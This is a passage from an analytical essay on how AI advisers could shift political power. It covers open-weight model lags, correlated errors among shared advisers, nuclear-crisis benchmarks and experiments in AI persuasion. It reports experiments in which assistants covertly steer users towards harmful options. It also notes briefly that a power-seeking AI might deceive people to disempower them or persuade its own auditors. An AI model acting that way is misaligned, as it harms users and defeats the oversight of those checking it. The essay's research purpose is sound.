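AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity, so the gap may be narrowing. All of these figures leave out the companies' unreleased models, which Raschka notes may have reached the same scores earlier. The figures also don't measure political strategy or persuasion, the abilities that matter most here. Test scores may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are in practice. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and fell short on open-ended ones that needed broader judgment. The open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined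 tasks.

A three-month lag also creates a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster. The frontier score on Raschka's index rose 31 points in those 93 days, from 337 to 368. If progress became three times as fast and the lag stayed the same, the gap would be 93 points.

### Whether power-seekers adopt the tools sooner

Power-seekers seem likely to adopt advice tools early, because they want an advantage and may be willing to ignore rules about procurement or confidential data that slow down a careful official. They may also be able to use more of the advice. If an adviser suggests ten ways to win an election and four of them are dishonest, an honest candidate can use only six.

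There are also reasons to expect that the best advice won't go to those who seek power. An autocrat may not want to describe a secret plan to a foreign company's system, and the restrictions of June 2026 gave every foreign government a reason not to depend on American models. Dishonest plans can backfire when people discover them. Commercial models also refuse some harmful requests, although Forethought points out that preparing a coup can look a lot like legal lobbying, and that a pattern may be visible only across many conversations. Leong's argument that reckless people are less likely to want wise advice also applies here, but it is much weaker for advice on how to win, which reckless people want as much as anyone.

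Direct evidence is lacking on whether people who seek power adopt AI advice tools sooner than others. The Swedish prime minister and the British technology secretary both used chatbots, but two known cases, both from democracies, aren't enough to answer the question. Researchers would have to measure people's desire for power separately from their wealth, age and job, which could also affect how soon they try new technology.

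### Who gains most from AI help

Experiments on who gains most from AI have compared people by skill, with differing results. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,179 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34 per cent, while the most experienced and skilled barely improved. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so it probably passed the best agents' methods on to the others.

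Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern among management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. On tasks that suited AI, consultants who started below average improved by 43 per cent and those above average by 17 per cent.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which small-business owners in Kenya could ask an AI mentor for business advice over WhatsApp. On average, the mentor had no detectable effect on their revenue and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15 per cent, while those whose businesses had been doing badly ended up about 8 per cent worse off. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed and how they carried it out.

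Later experiments have not settled the question. *When GenAI Increases Inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) found that AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker students at a university debating competition. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), the forecasting experiment with 991 participants, found that the AI assistant did not consistently help less skilled forecasters more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

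One explanation that fits most of these results is that weaker performers gain most when good answers are similar from case to case and can be copied, while stronger performers gain most when the user has to decide which suggestions suit an unusual situation. A support agent can paste in a reply, but a shopkeeper given five sensible suggestions has to know which one would work for that shop. If this explanation is right, and seeking power is more like running the shop, advice tools will help skilled political operators more than clumsy ones, at least until AI becomes good enough to choose among its own suggestions. All of these experiments used long-outdated models, so AI may already be getting better at making that choice.

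Skilled operators may also be wise, and some of them have jobs defending institutions. The Kenyan result would be good news if the people who are best at choosing advice were also the best at choosing goals, but none of the experiments measured whether they are. A business owner's profits reflect judgment about how to reach a goal, and a ruthless politician may also be good at that.

Helping weaker performers most would not be enough either. In the two-actor example, the second actor would have to improve by 0.175, compared with 0.05 for the first, just to bring *J* back to 0.55 after the shift in power. Another reason the customer support results don't carry over to contests for power is that one agent can resolve more problems without another resolving fewer, whereas one party can't win a larger share of the seats unless others lose some.

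### The dilemma of wide release

If unequal access is the problem, giving everyone the best tools is the obvious answer. Forethought recommends this for strategic advice in most cases, because such advice is useful to many people and wide access stops any one actor from gaining an overwhelming advantage. Where public release would be too dangerous, Forethought would still share the ability with several independent groups, including legislators from all parties.

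But a general-purpose model that gives excellent strategic advice may be excellent at other things too. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and produced working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues note that more than 200 million people use Firefox. This was a controlled test, but anyone who downloads the model could try the same thing, and the model's developers can't take it back.

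A power-seeker with a few followers or a terrorist group could therefore also gain from wide release. Someone who cares only about preventing coups would want to share the tools widely, but if terrorism were the only concern, it would make sense to tightly restrict access.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports both sides of the dispute. Clem Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company used an earlier open-weight GLM model, which was free to download, to help defend itself. Only the attacker had access to the OpenAI model. Papadatos, a critic, calls Delangue's claim overstated and says that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its methods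 in a week as a ransomware gang can.

The question became more pressing in October 2026, when disclosures of serious software flaws came so quickly that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert's best guess is that more people are now working to find and repair flaws, and that the strain on emergency responders may be a sign that the system is working. The surge could mean that attackers are winning or that defenders are finally looking for flaws. We can't tell which from the number of disclosures alone, or how much open-weight models contributed.

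Part of the dilemma disappears if we distinguish access to a model's advice from access to its weights. A company can let everyone consult a model through a website while blocking requests to write attacks and cutting off users who get around the block. But people then depend on the company, and on any government that can give it orders, as foreign users of Mythos found in June. Open weights remove that dependence, but the company can no longer enforce its blocks. Releasing an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier is a compromise. It gives defenders time to prepare and prevents anyone from being cut off completely, but it doesn't address the advantage of a company whose private models are much further ahead.

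Limiting access to defenders for a short period makes sense for hacking, because they can repair their systems before attackers get the same model. Strategic advice has no equivalent of a software patch. A parliament can't fix every weakness in a constitution in 13 days, so a delay gives the selected users an advantage and everybody else little in return. Wide access through companies' websites therefore looks like the better default for advice. To restrict hacking but not advice, developers would have to keep the two abilities separate inside one model, and it is unclear how reliably they can.

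### What data on access would settle

The most useful missing number is how far ahead the unreleased models are. Raschka's method could measure this if companies disclosed when an internal model first reached each score. The disclosures would need to cover persuasion and political strategy as well as coding and mathematics. Independent auditors would have to check them, since a company with a large lead might want to hide it.

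It also matters how many people share the lead. Companies and governments could report how many people can use their strongest models without the usual restrictions, and how much computing power the ten heaviest users use. Forethought already recommends that AI projects tell at least trusted outsiders who is using their systems, for what, and with how much computing power.

To find out whether power-seekers gain more, researchers could run a long political simulation with real prizes. They would first measure each player's strategic skill, desire for power and judgment about the common good. They would then randomly assign groups of players to have no AI adviser, the same adviser for everyone, or a much stronger adviser for one player. The results would give rough values for *d* and *m* in the formula above. If power moved towards players with poor judgment only when one player had a stronger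 adviser, the remedy would be to give everyone access to the same advice. Wide access would not be enough if power moved towards those players even when everyone had the same adviser.

The cut-off of June 2026 could provide some real-world evidence. Institutions in fifteen countries lost a strong model at short notice while American ones kept it, so researchers could compare their work before, during and after. The restriction may have been too brief to affect anything that changes as slowly as political power, but the comparison could show how much the institutions had come to rely on the model.

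Settling the dispute over open weights would require different records. For each major release, investigators would count the attacks they could trace to the model and the flaws that defenders repaired with its help, and weigh both by the harm caused or avoided. Attackers hide their methods, so the count of attacks would always be too low.

The danger of someone seizing power through better AI advice depends on how long their lead lasts and how many people share it. Seizing power this way would be hard with a lead of a few weeks that thousands of employees share, but a year's lead that only five executives can use would be dangerous even if none of them had yet tried to do so.

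## Whether shared advisers make people err together

Giving everyone the same excellent adviser would stop a few people from gaining power through better advice, but everyone would then share the adviser's mistakes. These correlated errors can make a society's collective judgment worse even if each member judges better than before.

### Why shared errors do not cancel

Suppose many analysts estimate how many soldiers a rival has moved to a border. If they work independently, some will guess too high and others too low, so most of their errors cancel out in the average. But if they all rely on the same faulty satellite analysis, they err in the same direction and averaging doesn't remove the error.

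Let each person's error have variance *v*, a measure of its typical size, and let any two people's errors have correlation *r*. The average of *n* people's estimates then has an error variance of

*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With independent errors, *r* is zero and this becomes *v*/*n*. Comparing the two expressions gives the effective number of independent judgments, which is how many independent people would do as well as the *n* people who share errors:

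*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A hundred deciders with *r* = 0.3 are worth about 3.3 independent ones. So are a million, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*.

Majority votes can also be less reliable when voters share an adviser. If five independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time, and all five are wrong only about once in 400 questions. If five people repeat what one such adviser told them, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time and all five are wrong the other 30 per cent. The average person is right equally often in both cases, so power-weighted judgment, *J*, would be the same.

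People made correlated errors long before AI, because they read the same newspapers and went to the same universities. AI advice makes a large group's average estimate worse if it raises the correlation between people's errors by a larger factor than it reduces the variance of each person's error. This is because the error variance of the average is close to *v* × *r*, where *v* is the variance of each person's error and *r* is the correlation between errors. Suppose AI advice halves *v* but raises *r* from 0.3 to 0.65. The product rises from 0.3 to 0.325 times the original *v*, so the group's average gets slightly worse even though each person's own estimates have become much more accurate.

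### How a better adviser can leave everyone worse off

Sharing an adviser can also do harm when people compete for the same opportunities. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking if they both use it. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest candidate on its ranking who is still available.

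If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it might spot a strong candidate the algorithm underrated. So an independent ranking can be worth having even if it is somewhat less accurate.

Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. A firm with a human evaluator does better if its rival uses a human evaluator too, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore do better if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm were slightly more accurate, each firm would do better by using it, whatever the other did, yet both would still be worse off than if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down all the traffic because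 every driver chooses to take it.

The losses in their examples are small. In one, the total quality of the people hired falls by about 4 per cent. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The paradox disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans, and it never arises for some patterns of error.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing their advisers selfishly get at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement, however many firms and advisers there are. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) The proof assumes that each adviser is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. If advisers are badly biased, the loss from selfish choices has no limit. The proof also assumes that no choice has negative value,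 which is reasonable for many hiring decisions but not for decisions that could start a war.

Funding decisions are a closer parallel to existential risk. If every foundation asks the same adviser which pandemic defences to fund, they may all overlook the same promising one.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using different chatbots would solve much of the problem if the chatbots erred independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on a different set of 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 per cent and 13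 per cent.

Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A government that consults several companies' models may therefore get less independent advice than it expects.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A trick question might also lead people to the same wrong answer, and the researchers did not compare the models with people.

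They also had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés suited various jobs, and treated the difference from a human's rating as the model's error. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. By the formula above, all 20 models together are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because an eccentric human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. But even if the true correlation were half as large, the 20 models would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

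Shared errors also make it harder for one AI system to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers.

In a simulated job market, 20 firms used different models and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen at random, although some of those rejected may have been unsuitable. In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Among the arrangements that used AI, firms did worst when they all shared a single model and best when they used the latest models from five companies. Those models shared more errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

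All of these models are now out of date. If the trend has continued, current models make fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors are ones that other models also make.

### Similar wording and similar decisions

Much of the research on whether AI makes people think alike measures what they write. In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that writers given story ideas by AI produced stories that readers rated as more creative, but that were more similar to one another.

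Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 responses to each request from each model. They scored how similar two responses were using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Different models' responses to the same request had average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the responses compared time to a river.

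These scores can be high even when the ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed many of the same responses in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that two different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 if they answered the same request. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" score as similar because both are short English metaphors about time. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models do converge, but less than the original comparison suggested.

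Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted 750 responses from 15 newer models by what each compared time to, and 80.5 per cent mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how often they would if asked the same question. The researchers tried to find out, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers their human participants submitted.

Even a reliable measure of similar wording would reveal little about whether people make the same mistakes. Two memos could recommend the same disastrous blockade without having a sentence in common, or be almost identical except for whether they recommend it. To measure correlated errors, researchers need to compare the recommendations and then find out which were wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice can make people's choices more similar, but this is harmful only if it leads them towards a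 mistake.

Similar writing could still matter if it reflects a similar view of the problem. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, worry about officials and citizens using a few similar models to summarise issues and prepare arguments. People might then agree because their models had similar training, and mistake this for agreement based on evidence. Competitors can publicly point out when a newspaper misleads its readers, but conversations with chatbots are private. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect companies to make models more varied for scientific research, where new ideas are valuable, but expect less variety in government and law, where people often prefer safe, consistent language.

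*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a similar effect, in which models settle on one meaning of a term that people would ordinarily argue about, such as "hate speech". If every foreign ministry's adviser used the same narrow definition of "aggression", diplomats might never discuss the alternatives.

### How AI pools what people know

People and AI systems learn from each other, so a widely used adviser also affects how a society combines its knowledge. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. In their model, each person starts with one imperfect clue about an unknown quantity, and the best possible estimate is the average of everyone's clues.

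In each round, people update their beliefs by averaging those of the people they listen to. If they also use an AI system, person *i*'s new belief is

(1 − *β*) × (weighted average of the beliefs of people *i* listens to) + *β* × (the AI system's answer)

where *β* is how much that person relies on AI. The AI system in turn updates its answer from what people currently believe. Everyone eventually agrees, but they may agree on the wrong answer.

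People can err together because members of a large, close-knit group mostly listen to one another, so the group's clues get counted several times. An AI system that learns from people's current beliefs picks up this repetition and passes it on to everybody. Its answer keeps more of the original clues if it updates slowly. If it updates too fast, there is no way of weighting people's beliefs that reliably makes society better informed across the range of possible social networks.

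In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, learning improves on every topic if each AI system specialises in one topic and learns from the people who know about it. Replacing these systems with a single general one makes learning worse on at least one topic. In practice, someone would have to know which people were well informed. People in the model also get no new evidence after the first round, whereas a real society can later find evidence that its consensus was wrong.

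AI could also reduce the supply of new clues. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a model in which people who get accurate answers from AI investigate less for themselves, and so produce fewer findings that others, including AI systems, could learn from. In this model, knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply, and curiosity and professional standards may prevent that.

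### A crisis between two governments with similar advisers

Suppose two rival nuclear states are both moving troops, but neither intends to attack. Each government asks an AI adviser what the other is doing, and each adviser has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly predicting an attack. If the advisers' errors have correlation *r*, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9.

| Correlation between the advisers' errors | Both governments expect an attack | At least one expects an attack |
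|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Whether a shared adviser makes war more likely depends on how many governments have to be wrong for war to start. Suppose two governments each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong in a crisis. If one calm government can defuse the crisis, war requires both to be wrong, and sharing an adviser whose errors affect both equally raises the risk from 1 to 10 per cent. If one frightened government is enough to start a war, sharing that adviser lowers the risk from 19 to 10 per cent.

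Shared advisers are therefore most dangerous where safety depends on several people having to agree. On the submarine B-59, requiring Arkhipov's consent would have added much less protection if he and the other two officers had relied on the same adviser.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, provide some evidence of how alike the advice would be. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between courses of action in 151 nuclear scenarios, varying which country was deciding. They asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 responses in total. The scenarios have no agreed correct answers, so the results show how similar the models' advice was, but not whether the models made the same errors.

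The models advised countries against seeking nuclear weapons in nearly every response. They differed most on how far to escalate a crisis. The Chinese model ERNIE recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 per cent of its responses, compared with 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on escalation. Governments using different models might therefore get quite different advice in a crisis.

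Even governments with the same adviser might get different advice. When asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of them, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The advice also varied by country. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, the lowest rate for any country. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), an earlier test with different models and choices, found that models were most likely to recommend threatening or using force when advising the United States or Britain. Some variation between countries may be reasonable, since they have different military doctrines.

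A careful government might deal with inconsistent answers by asking many times and following the majority, but this would make rivals' errors more alike. Suppose a model wrongly predicts an attack in 60 per cent of its answers to a particular question. If two governments each ask once, both get the wrong answer 36 per cent of the time. If each asks 101 times and follows the majority, both get it wrong about 96 per cent of the time. Asking repeatedly works well when the model is usually right. If it is wrong in only 40 per cent of its answers, following the majority almost eliminates the chance that both get it wrong.

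Models that behave differently may still overlook the same options. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models, and GPT-5.2 lost all its games. With a deadline, Claude won only a third and GPT-5.2 won three-quarters. Yet no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure. The games had winners and losers, which may have discouraged concessions. But if real advisers overlooked the same options, a president who consulted all three might never hear the case for backing down.

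### The case for a shared adviser

A shared adviser can be worth using even if it makes people err together, provided it is accurate enough. One that is right 90 per cent of the time does as well as a majority vote among nine independent people who are each right 70 per cent of the time. Real groups rarely have nine independent members. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the error variance of their average stays above 30 per cent of one person's, however many people are included. An adviser with a smaller error variance than that would do better than the average of any such group.

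A shared adviser could also help rivals agree. Two governments that trust the same forecast or the same inspector have fewer facts to argue about. Goldhaber fears the opposite danger, that different groups will follow advisers that disagree. In *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, he hopes that scientific institutions and structured debate could bring the advisers into agreement, and suggests giving AI systems a shared body of knowledge to reason from. This might well reduce disagreement, but any mistake in that shared knowledge would reach every adviser that used it.

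Jensen and colleagues' arms-control scenarios show how different advisers might prevent an agreement. ERNIE recommended cooperating in 59 per cent of its responses and GLM in 28 per cent. If those rates held in negotiations between a government advised by ERNIE and one advised by GLM, both models would recommend cooperating in at most 28 per cent of cases. Two governments that both used GLM would face the same limit, so sharing an adviser helps rivals cooperate only if that adviser often recommends it.

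People could also think more alike in some ways and less alike in others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect similar models to narrow the range of arguments people use, and personalised assistants to make each user surer of their existing beliefs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe models giving contested words the same meaning, but also models tuned for different political groups giving those groups different answers. In a crisis, both effects could do harm at once. Two governments' AI advisers might both present how to punish aggression as the only question, while each tells its own government that the other side is the aggressor.

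### Measuring which danger is greater

Researchers could randomly assign people to make forecasts alone, with one shared AI adviser, or with advisers from different companies, and measure the size of people's errors and the correlation between them. Surprising events make everyone err in the same direction even without AI, so the researchers would need the group working alone as a baseline. If *v* × *r* were higher with the shared adviser than without AI, the increase in correlation would outweigh the gain in accuracy. The researchers should report results for rare, high-stakes questions separately, because an adviser could improve average accuracy while leading everyone to miss the same disaster.

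Some of this would take very little work. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards already give many models the same questions, and urge leaderboard developers to track how often the models make the same mistakes. Adding people's answers would show how much of the overlap in mistakes comes from the questions.

Researchers could measure fragmentation by recruiting people with opposing political views who had used personalised assistants for months. They would put the same factual questions to each person's assistant and to a copy of the same model with no memory of the user. Fragmentation would be the greater danger if the personalised assistants gave opposing groups increasingly different answers, while correlated errors would be the greater danger if all the assistants gave the same wrong answers.

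A crisis game with experienced officials could test the two dangers together. Pairs of teams would play rival governments, using no AI, the same model, or different models, and the organisers would know whether each side planned to attack. They would count how often both teams misread each other, how often only one did, and how often the teams reached an agreement that benefited both. If both teams misread each other more often when they used the same model, that would support giving rivals different advisers. If teams with different models missed more agreements and misread each other at least as often, a shared adviser would be safer.

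## Whether trusted tools can be used to manipulate their users

Whoever controls an AI adviser used by millions of people can mislead them all at once. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) distinguishes persuasion, which openly offers arguments, from manipulation, which serves a hidden aim. People expect a campaign advert to persuade them and discount what it says, but they are less likely to discount advice from an assistant that has answered hundreds of their questions well.

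### How trust gives leverage

Opponents can read propaganda and reply to it, but an assistant answers in private and may give different people different answers. Timoneda (2026) held 7,500 conversations with six AI systems for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, using scripted users who differed only in their political identity. On abortion, the GPT system agreed with users on both sides, Grok accommodated only conservatives, and Claude took a position with 35 per cent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Users can't tell from the answers they get what an assistant tells other people.

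An assistant's answer also arrives when the user is about to choose, whereas a voter has to remember an advert until polling day. The developer can change the answers for everyone by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. By comparison, a hundred canvassers who each talk to 20 people a day would need 500 days to reach a million.

An adviser's good record also hides occasional lies. Suppose an adviser is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and its owner makes it lie about one question in a hundred. A minister thinks a treaty is equally likely to be good or bad. If she trusts the adviser's record, its endorsement will make her 90 per cent sure that the treaty is good, even if the endorsement is a lie. The lies reduce the adviser's overall accuracy only to 89.1 per cent. Someone checking answers at random would need about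 9,000 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. Someone who already suspected the answers about treaties could find the problem much faster.

### Who could steer an adviser

The developer has the most direct control over a tool's answers, through training, the system prompt and filters that block or alter answers. Timoneda points out that developers disclose only part of this process, so outsiders usually can't tell which step produced an answer, let alone whether anyone intended it. A single employee with access to the system prompt might be able to change it.

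A government could order a developer to change an assistant's answers, or the developer could change them to avoid trouble. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19 per cent of those asked in English. The Russian government might welcome that pattern, but the figures don't show that any government asked for it. The American restrictions of June 2026 applied to who could use a model, not to its answers.

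An advertiser, lobby group or political party could pay for favourable answers. The AI system itself could also mislead people if its goals differed from theirs. Forethought worries that if people couldn't check a power-seeking system's answers, it might deceive them in ways designed to disempower them. Unlike unintended errors, these deceptions would all serve the system's goals.

### What makes conversational AI persuasive

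The largest experiments tested open persuasion. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited tens of thousands of British adults to discuss a political statement with one of 19 models. The researchers told the model which side to argue, and participants rated their agreement with the statement before and after. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

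A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one percentage point, so an assistant's ability to personalise its arguments may matter less than people fear.

Facts mattered more. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But models pushed to supply many facts were less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

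Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. A manipulator might do just as well with true but one-sided facts, which a fact-checker would not flag.

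A manipulator may not need a leading model either. The researchers used a second model to choose whichever of a small model's possible replies seemed most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. Groups with little computing power could use such methods, although they would still have to win people's trust.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around real elections. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI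 chatbots can persuade voters*, add that the conversations had only three rounds of messages and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though Lin and colleagues had told them to stick to facts. So a developer who wanted to be fair to both sides could still give one side's supporters worse information.

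AI systems also now persuade better than experts, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

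The AI replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply, so it could shrink when people want a short answer. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

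The voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes. A trusted adviser with a hidden aim might have more influence because its users don't expect to be persuaded, or less because it has to avoid arousing suspicion.

### Experiments with hidden aims

Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a product or dealing with a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant and rated them again. Some assistants tried to help, while others secretly promoted a harmful option.

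In the emotional problems, 42 per cent of decisions shifted towards a harmful option after participants talked to a manipulative assistant, compared with 13 per cent after they talked to the helpful one. In the financial problems, about 60 per cent shifted with a manipulative assistant. With the helpful assistant, the paper reports 36 per cent in its abstract but 28 per cent in its results. Teaching the assistant established psychological tactics made little difference to these rates, so a hidden aim was enough to produce the shift. Between 76 and 87 per cent of participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. However, participants had little reason to check the advice because nothing real was at stake.

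In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a real but small choice by asking 2,012 regular readers to pick an e-book to keep. They secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and scored how accurately participants could name those books.

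| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy at naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

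Hiding the persuasion made it considerably weaker, which supports the idea that a covert adviser has to hold back. But the covert chatbot still sold almost twice as many sponsored books as the search page. The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. They may have lost little, since one novel can be about as good as another, and in that case disappointment would not have alerted them to the manipulation. With a treaty or a pandemic plan, the loss could be enormous but take years to appear.

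Tools that people don't think of as advisers can also influence them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant whose suggestions were either favourable to social media or critical of it. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The shifts were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Even when the assistant contradicted their view, only 30 per cent of participants noticed that it was unbalanced.

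*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by some of the same researchers, with 2,582 people. Biased suggestions about standardised tests moved opinions more than a list of the same arguments did, and they moved opinions even among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. In the second experiment, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, the researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither made any difference.

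According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, opinions moved by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, points out that changing 20,000 votes in Pennsylvania could flip an election. But neither set of experiments tested whether the change lasted, so people may have returned to their old opinions before they could vote.

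### Grok and the arrival of advertising

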